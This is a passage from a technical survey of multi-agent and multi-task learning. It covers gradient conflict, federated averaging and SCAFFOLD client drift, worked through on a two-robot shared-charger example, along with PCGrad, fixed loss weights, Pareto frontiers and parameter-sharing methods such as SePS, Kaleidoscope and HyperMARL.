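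In the last experiment, the researchers again used the large and small robots joined by a bar, to test how the team recovers from disruption. Both gaps in the wall were wide at first. During training, they narrowed one gap so that the large robot no longer fit, widened it again, and later narrowed it a second time. They compared robots that had separate networks and no constraint on diversity to robots that shared one network.

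| Training iterations | Gaps | Separate networks | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Both wide | Succeed, with low diversity | Succeeds |
| 100–700 | One narrow | Fall to about 50% success, then recover | Falls to about 50% success |
| 700–900 | Both wide | Succeed, and diversity stays high | Succeeds |
| From 900 | One narrow | Still succeed | Falls again |

The robots with separate networks had learned to send the large robot to the large gap, and they kept this skill when they did not need it. Training did little to discourage it, because taking separate routes did not reduce their reward when both gaps were wide. The second disruption was identical to the first, so the experiment shows that the team remembered a solution, but not that it could adapt quickly to a new problem. The robots again could not observe their own sizes, and a shared network that received this information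 might have learned the same skill.

### Making teammates compete

*Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (Mai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) draws on research in sociology suggesting that moderate competition can help groups make decisions. Its method, CoDiCon, gives each agent a ranked bonus in addition to the common reward. At each step, a central network assigns the agents different bonuses, and agent i trains on r + λbᵢ, where r is the common reward, bᵢ is the agent's bonus and λ is the bonus's weight. One agent can rise in the ranking only if another falls, so the bonuses make a common-reward game mixed-motive during training.

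Mai and colleagues define conflict as a negative inner product between the gradients of the team's reward and an agent's bonus with respect to the agent's action uᵢ:

∇r · ∇bᵢ < 0.

When this holds, adjusting an action slightly in the direction that raises the bonus fastest lowers the team's reward. The definition requires actions that can change by small amounts, but the football players in the tests choose from 19 separate actions.

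The ranking network learns in two ways. It keeps the bonuses spread out and close to a fixed list of numbers, which the method draws at random before training, with 20% positive and 80% negative. It also learns which bonuses help the team. If J is the expected task return, η the parameters of the ranking network, and θ′ the agents' parameters after they train on the bonuses, the chain rule gives

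∇J with respect to η = (∇J with respect to θ′) · (the change in θ′ per change in η).

If a higher bonus for one agent leads to an update that improves the team's score, the ranking network raises that bonus. This is another answer to the objection about changing the optimum, because the task reward helps determine what the bonus rewards. Mai and colleagues say that this keeps training aligned with the original task, but the guarantee is limited because the network accounts for only the next update and must also match a list of numbers unrelated to the task.

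Their version of Pac-Men shows how an identity bonus can go wrong. The four rooms are equally far from the center, but one has much more food than the others, and a single agent can't collect all of it in the 17 steps available. The best plan is for one agent to leave its nearest room and help in the one with the most food. Agents trained with Jiang and Lu's identity bonus spread out over all four rooms, while those trained with CoDiCon learned to send two agents to the room with the most food.

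In this maze, competition made the agents less spread out. Mai and colleagues suggest that a teammate learned to follow the agent in the full room because that agent ranked high. CoDiCon also did better than the methods they compared it with on three football tasks and most of the StarCraft battles. It did worse in the two battles where they tested it without the training terms that enforce the ranking, so the ranking seems to account for some of the benefit.

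Competition can also produce narrow specialists. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, eight learners competing for niches reached an average specialization score of 0.756, compared with 0.167 for standard multi-agent methods that train on a common objective. The standard methods used published settings and were not tuned for the comparison. The score measures how narrow each learner is, not how well it performs its tasks.

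### Training together, then specializing

Agents can also learn common skills before they start to differ. *Breaking the Mold* (Juang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a method called Comparative Advantage Maximization. In the first stage, a single network controls a whole population of characters and receives each character's identity as input. The characters learn by fighting one another and past versions of themselves. The training objective includes the mutual information between two agents' actions, which encourages those actions to depend on each other. It does not include the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory, so it does not directly reward agents for being recognizable.

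In the second stage, each character gets its own policy and trains to beat the fixed population from the first stage. The specialists then join the pool of opponents. A character departs from the common policy when doing so helps it win, and no term in the objective rewards difference for its own sake. This avoids the problem of the two docks.

Juang and colleagues tested the method in Naruto Mobile, a fighting game with more than 300 characters that have different speeds, ranges and skills. They compared eight specialists with the eight agents those specialists had started from, using 1,000 games for each pairing. Win rates improved by 13.2% overall, and seven of the eight specialists did better than before. The average distance between agents' patterns of skill use rose from 0.921 to 1.059, or 14.9%. In a further test with populations of 8 and 50 characters, 14 of the 16 specialists they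 evaluated outperformed their earlier versions and two did worse.

Naruto Mobile is a two-player, zero-sum game, so the specialists' extra wins can't show that specialization helps agents cooperate. The specialists also received more training against the kind of opponents they later faced in the tests, so some of their improvement may come from learning those opponents' weaknesses rather than from using a character's strengths better.

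The second stage trains each agent in a separate round, which Juang and colleagues note can take considerable time in large populations. They suggest grouping similar agents and training one policy per group, which would save computation but again require agents with somewhat different needs to share a policy.

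## When different optima pull a shared variable in opposite directions

A single shared variable is enough to show what can happen when agents with different needs share a policy. Suppose two robots share a charger that can stand at any position z along a wall. Robot 1 does best with the charger at 0, and robot 2 does best with it at 1. Most research on this problem trains networks to lower a loss, a number that measures error or cost, so let the robots' losses be

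f₁(z) = ½z² and f₂(z) = (9/2)(z − 1)².

The curvature of a loss is the rate at which its slope changes. It is 1 for robot 1 and 9 for robot 2, so moving the charger a given distance from a robot's best position raises the loss nine times as much for robot 2 as for robot 1.

### Conflict at a point

CoDiCon defines conflict as a negative inner product between two gradients at some point. This definition, which researchers call gradient conflict, applies to shared variables as well as to actions. A small gradient descent step on f₁ with learning rate κ changes f₂ by about −κ∇f₁ · ∇f₂, so f₂ rises if the inner product is negative. Researchers often report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which has the same sign as the inner product and ranges from −1 to 1.

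The slopes of the robots' losses are z and 9(z − 1). If the charger is to the left of 0, both slopes are negative and both robots gain from moving it right. To the right of 1, both gain from moving it left. Between 0 and 1 the slopes have opposite signs, so any small move helps one robot and harms the other.

The sum of the losses has slope 10z − 9, so the collective optimum is 0.9. This is much closer to robot 2's optimum because robot 2's loss rises more steeply. The average of the two optima, 0.5, gives a total loss of 1.25, compared with 0.45 at 0.9.

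At 0.9 the slopes are 0.9 and −0.9, which cancel. The gradients of any two smooth losses also cancel at a minimum of their sum, so they are either both zero or exactly opposite. A cosine of −1 between them at the end of training can therefore mean that the learner has found the best compromise, not that training has failed.

Gradients can also conflict when the objectives share an optimum. The losses ½x² and ½(y − x)² are both 0 at x = y = 0, but at the point (1, 2) their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), whose inner product is −1. Gradient descent on the sum, with small steps, still leads to the shared optimum. Gradient conflict at one point therefore doesn't show that the objectives have different optima.

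### Averaging copies that have drifted apart

Different optima can distort the result when participants train separately. In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals train a common model without handing over their data. In each round of the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), a server sends out the current model, each client trains its own copy for several steps, and the server averages the copies. Taking several steps per round reduces communication, but *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020) shows that it causes client drift. Each copy moves toward its own client's optimum, so the server's model moves toward the average of those optima instead of the collective optimum.

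The two robots' losses show where this process settles. Let a be a client's curvature and c its optimum. One step of size η moves the client's copy from y to y − ηa(y − c), which multiplies its distance from c by 1 − ηa. After K steps, the copy has covered a fraction w = 1 − (1 − ηa)ᴷ of the distance from the server's value to c. The average stops changing when the clients' moves cancel:

w₁(c₁ − z) + w₂(c₂ − z) = 0, so z = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂) / (w₁ + w₂).

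With a step size of 0.1, w₁ is 1 − 0.9ᴷ and w₂ is 1 − 0.1ᴷ. The last column of the table shows the fraction of the distance to the settling point that remains after each round.

| Local steps per round | Settles at | Total loss there | Distance left after a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 17% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0% |

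With more local steps, the model settles in fewer rounds but further from the collective optimum. Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning*, call this a speed-accuracy conflict. They prove that, for quadratic losses, FedAvg minimizes a different objective from the intended one. With ten local steps, the robots' copies in effect minimize a weighted sum in which robot 1's loss has 85% of the weight.

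Smaller steps reduce the bias but slow progress. With ten steps of 0.01, the model settles at 0.86, but 65% of the distance to that point remains after each round. Another remedy, FedProx, adds a pull toward the server's model to each local step. With a pull of strength 1 and ten steps of 0.1, the model settles at 0.67 instead of 0.61. Mitra and colleagues prove that, in general, FedProx also minimizes a distorted objective.

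The bias disappears if the curvatures are equal, because then w₁ = w₂. If both robots had curvature 1, the model would settle at 0.5, the collective optimum, for any number of local steps. The robots' optima would be as far apart as before, and the slopes between them would still have opposite signs. In this example, the bias requires both different optima and different curvatures.

### Correcting the drift

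SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, corrects each local step with an estimate of how the client's gradient differs from the average. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the participating clients the model, x, and its estimate of the average gradient, c.
2. Each client i copies x and takes K steps of the form y ← y − η(∇fᵢ(y) − cᵢ + c), where cᵢ is an estimate of its own gradient.
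3. The client updates cᵢ, either by calculating its gradient at x or, more cheaply, by averaging the gradients from the steps it has just taken.
4. The server uses the changes in the clients' models and estimates to update x and c.

At 0.9, accurate gradient estimates are 0.9 for robot 1, −0.9 for robot 2 and 0 for the average. The corrected gradient is then 0 for both robots, so neither copy moves. Under FedAvg, ten steps with a step size of 0.1 would move robot 1's copy from 0.9 to 0.31 and robot 2's from 0.9 to 1, and their average would fall to 0.66.

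Even with the correction, taking too many local steps per round can move the shared variable farther from 0.9. If the estimates are exact at the start of each round and the step size is still 0.1, one step per round halves the distance to 0.9, and three steps leave less than 5% of it. Ten steps overshoot and leave 91% of the distance on the other side, and with twelve or more the distance grows. This happens because the corrected steps start in the right direction, but each robot then uses its own curvature, 1 or 9, instead of the average, 5.

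Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of plain averaging (FedAvg). Let G measure how much the clients' gradients differ. For any G and any minimum curvature μ, there are losses for which FedAvg with at least two local steps has an error of at least a constant times G²/(μR²) after R rounds, even if every client takes part and calculates exact gradients. On these losses, reducing the error by a factor of 100 can take ten times as many rounds. The corresponding upper bound for SCAFFOLD does not contain G, and with exact gradients the number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

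They also tested both methods on images of handwritten characters, divided among 100 clients, with a fifth of them taking part in each round. The images were sorted by label in one version, so different clients had different characters, and shuffled in the other. The table shows how many rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy.

| Passes over local data per round | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, shuffled | SCAFFOLD, shuffled |
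|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 83 | 60 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | Over 1,000 | 266 | 4 | 4 |

With shuffled data the correction made little difference after the first row, because the clients' losses were nearly the same. With sorted data, extra local training slowed FedAvg, as the theory predicts. But local steps sometimes helped despite the drift, since a method that takes only one step per round needed 317 rounds on the sorted data, more than FedAvg with a single pass.

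### What later analyses add

The charger example uses exact gradients, but in practice clients estimate them from random samples of their data. In *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025) prove that when SCAFFOLD uses such estimates, doubling the number of clients halves the number of gradients each client has to calculate, up to a limit. SCAFFOLD still removes the bias caused by differences between clients, but the random updates introduce a small bias that adding clients does not remove.

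Tovmasvan, Hanzely and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity*, clarify how much local training can help. Let L be the largest curvature, δ the typical difference between a client's curvature and the average, and D₀ the initial distance from the optimum. For convex losses and exact gradients, the gap in loss after R rounds of K steps is at most of order

(L/K + δ) · D₀²/R.

For the two robots, L is 9 and δ is 4, so the factor in brackets is 13 with one local step, 8.5 with two and 4.9 with ten. It never falls below 4. Adding local steps helps little once K reaches about L/δ, which is 2.25 here. The original SCAFFOLD paper derived this rule for quadratic losses. The 2026 analysis extends it to other convex losses and proves matching lower bounds for the constant-step-size versions it studies.

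The distance between the clients' optima does not appear in the formula. If all clients have the same curvature, δ is 0 and the bound keeps improving with more local steps, even if their optima are far apart. But the result assumes that every client takes part in every round. Tovmasvan and colleagues show that if only the participating clients refresh their estimates, even clients with identical losses may not get the full benefit of extra steps.

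### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

A single learner with access to all the gradients can avoid client drift by adding them before every step, but it may still make poor progress if the gradients conflict. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict alone is not harmful, since the summed gradient still leads to a lower total loss. They expect trouble when conflict coincides with high curvature and a large difference in gradient size.

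All three conditions hold when the charger is at 0.5, where the slopes are 0.5 and −4.5. Suppose the learner uses a learning rate of 0.25, so the summed slope of −4 moves the charger to 1.5. Based on the slopes at the start, robot 1's loss should rise by 0.5 and robot 2's should fall by 4.5. Instead, robot 1's loss rises by 1 and robot 2's doesn't change, because the charger is now as far above robot 2's optimum as it was below it before. A learning rate of 0.1 would have moved the charger straight to 0.9.

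Yu and colleagues' method, projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad), changes the gradients instead of the learning rate. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other. The replacement for g₁ is

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂.

Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), which have an inner product of −1. PCGrad replaces g₁ with (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (½, ½), which is perpendicular to g₂, and replaces g₂ with (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g₁. The replacements sum to (½, 3/2), while the original gradients sum to (0, 1). With more than two objectives, PCGrad repeats the projection for each conflicting pair in random order.

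These vectors are the gradients of ½x² and ½(y − x)² at (1, 2), where both losses are 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a plain step leaves the first loss at 0.5 and lowers the second to 0.405. PCGrad lowers the second by the same amount and also lowers the first to 0.451, but its update is 58% longer. A plain step of that length would reduce the total loss from 1 to 0.854, slightly better than PCGrad's 0.856, so in this example the projection spreads the improvement over both objectives but doesn't reduce the total faster.

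PCGrad does badly with one shared variable because opposing slopes lie on the same line, so each projection removes the whole gradient. If the charger starts at −0.1, where both robots gain from moving it right, a learning rate of 0.02 takes it to 0.1. There the slopes conflict and PCGrad stops, far from the collective optimum. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' proof that, for two convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the optimum or a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. They add that exact opposition is unlikely in practice because learners estimate gradients from random samples. That is plausible for a network with millions of parameters, where gradients rarely lie on one line.

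Another theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as a plain gradient step. The gradients must conflict enough and differ in size, the curvature must be high, and the learning rate must be large. If L is the maximum curvature of the total loss, the learning rate must be at least 2/L, but the convergence theorem allows at most 1/L. No learning rate therefore satisfies both theorems, and at 2/L plain gradient descent can already overshoot. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method called CAGrad, also objects that PCGrad is hard to analyze because it has no clear objective at each step.

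Yu and colleagues report faster learning and better final performance in their experiments, with a gain of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) adapts the projection to agents with separate rewards. Each agent calculates one gradient for its own return and another for the average return. If the two conflict, it follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would harm the other. In three simulated games, the method produced higher overall welfare than the alternatives while keeping the agents' returns fair.

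Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough update of this kind lowers neither the agent's own return nor the average return. The proof covers changes to one agent's parameters at a time. When several agents update at once, each update protects that agent's own return and the average, but it may lower another agent's return.

### Do fixed weights work as well?

The simplest alternative is to choose fixed weights before training and minimize the weighted sum of the losses. Equal weights place the charger at 0.9, and giving 90% of the weight to robot 1 places it at 0.5. Any other position between 0 and 1 can be reached by choosing different weights. To be worth using, a method that adjusts gradients during training has to achieve something that no fixed weights can, or at least save the designer from searching for good ones.

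Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found no such advantage. They trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results formed a trade-off curve between the two languages. PCGrad and the other specialized methods only reached points on this curve, and in most runs the weights they implicitly gave the languages hardly changed during training. When the researchers replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had far fewer examples, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages at once, and the specialized methods did worse.

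Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) added the losses together without tuning the weights at all, and used standard techniques against overfitting. No specialized method consistently beat this approach on the image tasks or in reinforcement learning, where PCGrad's reported gain had been large. They suggest that the specialized methods may work partly by reducing overfitting, which standard techniques can also do with less computation.

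Poor tuning could explain why earlier comparisons favored the specialized methods. Xin and colleagues found that results varied six to seven times as much across only three widely spaced learning rates as across random seeds. Repeating each run with new seeds, as researchers often do, would not reveal poor tuning.

Recent work still disagrees about how much conflict matters. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues that fixed weights handle conflict badly. It reports a negative ratio of 53.8% between the gradients for writing a report and those for meeting clinical constraints, and takes this as confirmation that the conflict is intrinsic. But a good compromise also produces opposing gradients, so that figure alone does not show that fixed weights have failed.

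Other results suggest that conflict is often harmless. In *MTV* (2026), which trains one image network on several objectives, gradients conflicted in about 16% to 24% of batches, depending on the pair of objectives. But the average cosine similarity between gradients was positive, and adding objectives caused no clear trade-off. *Forest-Chat* (2026), which presents a system for detecting and describing changes in forests, compared PCGrad, CAGrad and a third method, and found that the system needed none of them on most performance measures.

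Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested directly whether less conflict leads to better results. Their small network had to draw colored five-by-five grids from descriptions and answer questions about them. They trained it in 63 configurations, using seven ways of combining the gradients. Conflict early in training had a correlation of only −0.198 with the final score, and the confidence interval included zero. One of the network's six blocks was an exception, with a correlation of −0.36. Suppressing conflict by increasing amounts left the final score about the same.

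Adding the losses gave an average score of 0.814, compared with 0.820 for a version of PCGrad. The method with the least measured conflict scored only 0.694. This is good evidence that lowering conflict is not a reliable goal in itself, but most configurations learned to draw almost perfectly, which left little trade-off to improve. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot determine from a small synthetic task what happens in large models.

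Some researchers use gradient information to improve a weighted sum instead of replacing it. *AutoScale* (2025) compares 19 sets of fixed weights by gradient conflict, differences in gradient size and instability to find what distinguishes good weights from bad ones. *WePM* (2026), which combines several tasks in one model, doesn't change gradient directions. It sets each task's weight and how often it appears in training, so that differences in loss scale or amount of data don't determine the balance by accident.

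### The Pareto frontier

The trade-off curve in the translation experiment is an estimate of a Pareto frontier. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto optimal solutions. With the charger at 1.5, both robots have a loss of 1.125. Moving the charger to 1 reduces their losses to 0.5 and 0, so 1.5 is not on the frontier. Every position from 0 to 1 is on the frontier, because any move from there makes at least one robot worse off.

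This explains why methods that look for a direction that lowers every loss at once may stop early. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) uses one such method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, to train networks. If the charger is at 0.1, no such direction exists, so the algorithm leaves it there, even though moving it to 0.9 would reduce the total loss from 3.65 to 0.45. How the loss is divided among the robots then depends on where the charger started rather than on anyone's judgment.

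Fixed positive weights always lead to a Pareto-optimal solution if training finds the minimum of the weighted sum. For convex losses, suitable weights can also reach every point on the frontier, as Xin and colleagues explain. In some other problems, weights can't reach every Pareto-optimal solution. Suppose a designer can choose only among three solutions, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), all of them Pareto optimal. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced solution always has a weighted loss of 0.6, while one of the others has at most 0.5. No weights will select the balanced solution, so a different method could in principle do better. Neural networks have non-convex losses, but Xin and colleagues found no such advantage in their translation experiments.

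Changing what the agents share can move the frontier. If each robot had its own charger, both losses could be 0. In the translation experiment, Xin and colleagues found that larger networks improved the whole curve. The specialized methods had slowed training from about twelve steps per second to about five. A network four times as deep slowed training by a similar amount but did better on both languages.

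No training method can fully satisfy both robots while they share one charger, because robot 1's loss is 0 only at position 0 and robot 2's only at position 1. The designer must choose a compromise. Minimizing the total loss puts the charger at 0.9, where robot 1 has 90% of the total loss. Minimizing the loss of the worse-off robot puts it at 0.75, where each robot has a loss of about 0.28 and the total is a quarter higher than at 0.9.

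## One neural network trained by many agents

A neural network has many parameters and can respond differently to different inputs, so agents with different needs can share one without compromise if part of the input identifies the agent. Training the shared network is difficult, however, because each agent's experience changes parameters that the others also use.

### Why agents share a network

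Parameter sharing gives each parameter more data. If sixteen robots each record a thousand steps, a separate network for each robot learns from only a thousand steps, while a shared network learns from all sixteen thousand. *Kaleidoscope* (Li, Pan and Zhang, 2024) gives this as the main reason a shared network generally did better than separate networks in its tests, as long as the shared network also received each agent's number.

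The extra data matters most when rewards are rare. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis et al., 2021) used a version of the simulated warehouse in which each robot has a color and receives a reward only for delivering shelves of that color. Sixteen robots in two colors earned a total return of 0.33 with separate networks and 21.3 with one shared network that also received each robot's number. A robot with its own network learns little until it happens to complete a delivery, whereas a robot using a shared network also learns from the other robots' deliveries.

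Sharing one network also saves memory and computation. In a test with 200 agents, Christianos and colleagues could not train separate networks because that would have required 200 sets of parameters.

### Telling agents apart

If two agents observe the same thing, a shared network gives both the same action probabilities. The usual remedy is an agent identifier, an extra input that differs between agents. It is typically a list of zeros with a single 1, so the second of four agents has (0, 1, 0, 0). *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) appends such a list to each observation so that agents sharing a network can take on different roles.

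Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that identifiers are enough in principle. Suppose each agent i has an optimal policy πᵢ. Once every observation carries its agent's number, no two agents can produce the same input, so a single policy can follow a different rule for each agent:

π(a | o, i) = πᵢ(a | o).

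If the agents' observations or actions come in lists of different lengths, padding the shorter lists with zeros lets one network handle them all.

The argument shows only that a suitable policy exists, although Terry and colleagues describe it as proof that learning can converge to optimal policies. The first layer of a typical network computes Wo + Veᵢ + b, where o is the observation and eᵢ the identifier. Because eᵢ contains a single 1, Veᵢ is one column of V. The identifier therefore gives each agent its own offsets to the hidden units, and the agents share every other parameter. Training still has to find offsets and shared weights that together produce the right behavior for every agent.

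### Two games with opposite demands

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman et al., 2024) examines how well training does this in two games where each of n agents chooses one of n actions. Rewards depend on k, the number of agents that chose the same action, including the agent itself. In the Specialization game, an agent receives 1/k, which equals 1 only when nobody else chose its action. In the Synchronization game, it receives 1/(n − k + 1), which equals 1 only when everyone chose the same action. The agents play ten rounds, and in each round they observe what everyone did in the previous one.

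The table shows average rewards over ten training runs. The last column, calculated from the payoff rules, shows what the agents would earn by choosing uniformly at random.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with identifiers | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Specialization | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
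| Specialization | 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Specialization | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Synchronization | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synchronization | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Synchronization | 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Synchronization | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Shared networks lose reward when the agents have to act differently, and separate networks lose it when the agents have to act the same. Without identifiers, all agents sharing a network receive the same input and end up choosing the same action, which earns the maximum in the Synchronization game and 1/n, the minimum, in the Specialization game. Randomizing would help in the Specialization game, but with two agents, a single round is the same as the coin-tossing taxis' game with every reward halved, so a shared policy without identifiers earns at most 0.75 on average.

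The lead of separate networks in the Specialization game is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. With sixteen agents, they earned no more than random choice in either game. Random choices earn a good reward when agents should differ and a poor one when they should match, so the payoff rules explain much of why large teams had opposite results in the two games. Training also lasted only 10,000 steps, and the total number of parameters was similar for separate and shared networks, so each of the sixteen separate networks had only about 1,100 parameters, compared with 18,512 in the shared network with identifiers.

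The results for the network with identifiers are more informative, because it did worse than chance in the Specialization game. In that game, each different action the agents choose adds 1 to the team's total reward, so the average reward is the number of different actions divided by n. A reward of 0.13 with sixteen agents means they used only about two different actions, while random choice would produce about ten. The reward of 0.55 in the Synchronization game does not imply much disagreement, since one agent out of sixteen choosing differently lowers the average from 1 to 0.47.

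### Where the gradients conflict

Tessera and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient conflict, which they measure by the cosine between two agents' gradients. In the Specialization game, this cosine was negative when the shared network received observations and identifiers together. When the network received only the identifier, the cosine was close to 0 and the agents received more reward at every team size.

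In the one-shot version of the game, which has no previous round to observe, the shared network with identifiers stayed close to the maximum reward with up to 32 agents. It also did well in one-shot Synchronization. Sharing parameters is therefore not enough to cause the failure.

The structure of the first layer helps explain this pattern. The gradient for each weight is the input that it multiplies times an error signal for the hidden unit that it feeds. If two agents have inputs xᵢ and xⱼ and error signals δᵢ and δⱼ, the inner product of their gradients over these weights is

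(δᵢ · δⱼ)(xᵢ · xⱼ).

With identifiers alone, xᵢ · xⱼ is 0, because the two lists have their 1s in different places. When both agents also receive the same observation o, xᵢ · xⱼ becomes o · o, which equals n if the observation marks each of the n previous actions with a 1, as the reported parameter counts suggest. Agents that need different actions can then produce opposing error signals for the same weights, and xᵢ · xⱼ grows with the size of the team. Even with identifiers alone, the agents share biases and later layers, so their gradients are not exactly orthogonal.

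Removing the observation from the input changes more than the amount of conflict. It shrinks the network, from 18,512 parameters to 2,128 with sixteen agents, and it removes information that the agents don't need, because a fixed assignment of actions solves the game. Tessera and colleagues note that the two inputs give different results even with two agents, when the observation is small, so size alone is an unlikely explanation. But the network without observations still has an easier problem to learn, and it would be useless in most tasks.

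Adding parameters does not seem to solve the problem. Christianos and colleagues trained ten agents to find landmarks of their own color when they could not observe any agent's color. In a harder version, agents of different colors also had different kinds of observations. There, a shared network with identifiers performed much worse with as few as three colors, and it still performed poorly when they widened it so that its parameters grew in proportion to the number of colors. They conclude that the agents interfered with each other's learning, since the network probably had enough capacity.

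Learning can also be slow when gradients don't conflict. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies a single agent whose task has several phases, and identifies gradient dilution, not conflict, as the main obstacle in its experiments. Dilution occurs because the average of M orthogonal gradients of equal size has a cosine similarity of only 1/√M with each of them. With sixteen agents sharing a network, that would be 0.25, so most of each shared step would serve the other agents.

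### Grouping similar agents

Selective Parameter Sharing (SePS), the method that Christianos and colleagues propose, gives one network to each group of similar agents. It forms the groups before the agents learn their task:

1. The agents act at random, and the method records their observations, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder turns each agent's number into a short list of numbers, z.
3. A decoder receives z along with an agent's observation and action, and learns to predict its next observation and reward.
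4. A clustering algorithm groups agents with similar values of z.

The decoder's only information about an agent's identity is z, so agents whose actions have similar effects and earn similar rewards get similar values of z. In the warehouse, the groups matched the robots' colors, although the observations did not include color. With sixteen robots, the return rose to 32.3, compared with 21.3 for the single network with identifiers. Agents in different groups share no parameters, so their gradients cannot conflict, and agents within a group still learn from each other's experience.

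This requires extra data and computation before training, although Christianos and colleagues found that the extra data was a tiny fraction of what reinforcement learning usually requires. In a task with 30 agents, SePS took about half as long to train as separate networks. Choosing too many groups did little harm in the warehouse, but choosing too few lowered returns.

SePS cannot separate agents that start out identical but need different roles. The two coin-tossing taxis, for example, have the same rewards and the same effects on the world, so SePS would probably put them in one group. The same applies to the agents in the Specialization game. Christianos and colleagues suggest repeating the grouping with trained policies, but if all the agents learned the same policy, there would still be no differences to group them by.

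### Giving agents different parts of a network

Masks can also divide a shared network by switching off different parts for different agents. *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) groups agents as SePS does, but uses each group's average z to generate a mask instead of training a separate network for each group. A small network with fixed random weights turns this average into a number between 0 and 1 for every hidden unit in the shared network, and the group uses only the units whose number exceeds 0.2.

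With 30 agents in three groups, adaptive sharing uses one set of policy parameters, SePS uses three, and separate networks use 30. Adaptive sharing performed about as well as separate networks at finding colored landmarks and did best at foraging, but the comparison used only four training runs per task. Masks also isolate groups less than separate networks do. If two groups each keep a random 80% of the hidden units, they share 64% of the units and can still interfere with each other through them.

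Kaleidoscope, the method of Li and colleagues, learns the masks during training and applies them to individual weights. Each agent has its own threshold for every weight and uses only the weights whose size exceeds their thresholds. If a shared weight is 0.6 and two agents have thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the first uses 0.6 and the second uses 0. An added training term encourages the masks to differ, and the method occasionally resets weights that every agent has switched off.

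Without the added term, masking lowered performance, which Li and colleagues attribute to each agent's network having fewer parameters. This makes it hard to credit the masks themselves with reducing interference. The term also directly rewards differences between the agents' networks, so it carries some of the risk of a diversity bonus when agents should act alike.

Kaleidoscope reduces the computation needed to choose an action by about 10% to 32%, depending on the benchmark, because the network can skip weights that are switched off. Training is less efficient because Kaleidoscope learns a threshold for every weight and every agent. The thresholds alone are as numerous as the weights would be if each agent had its own network.

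### Generating each agent's weights

HyperMARL uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Each agent i has an identifying list of numbers, eᵢ, and the hypernetwork g, with parameters ψ, turns it into that agent's policy parameters:

θᵢ = g(eᵢ; ψ).

The agent's policy then receives observations in the usual way. Training adjusts only ψ and, in one version, the lists eᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the expected return is

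∇J(ψ) = Σ DᵢZᵢ, summed over the agents,

where Dᵢ describes how a small change in ψ would change θᵢ, and

Zᵢ = E[A ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)].

Zᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient for agent i's own network. It depends on the advantage A and on hᵢ, the agent's history of observations and actions. Dᵢ depends only on the agent's identity and on ψ, so random variation in the agents' experience does not affect it within an update.

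Tessera and colleagues argue that this separation averages out each agent's noise before the agents' updates mix. The order of averaging cannot explain the benefit by itself, because multiplying by a fixed Dᵢ gives the same result before or after averaging. The benefit more plausibly comes from Dᵢ differing between agents, which lets their networks move in different directions.

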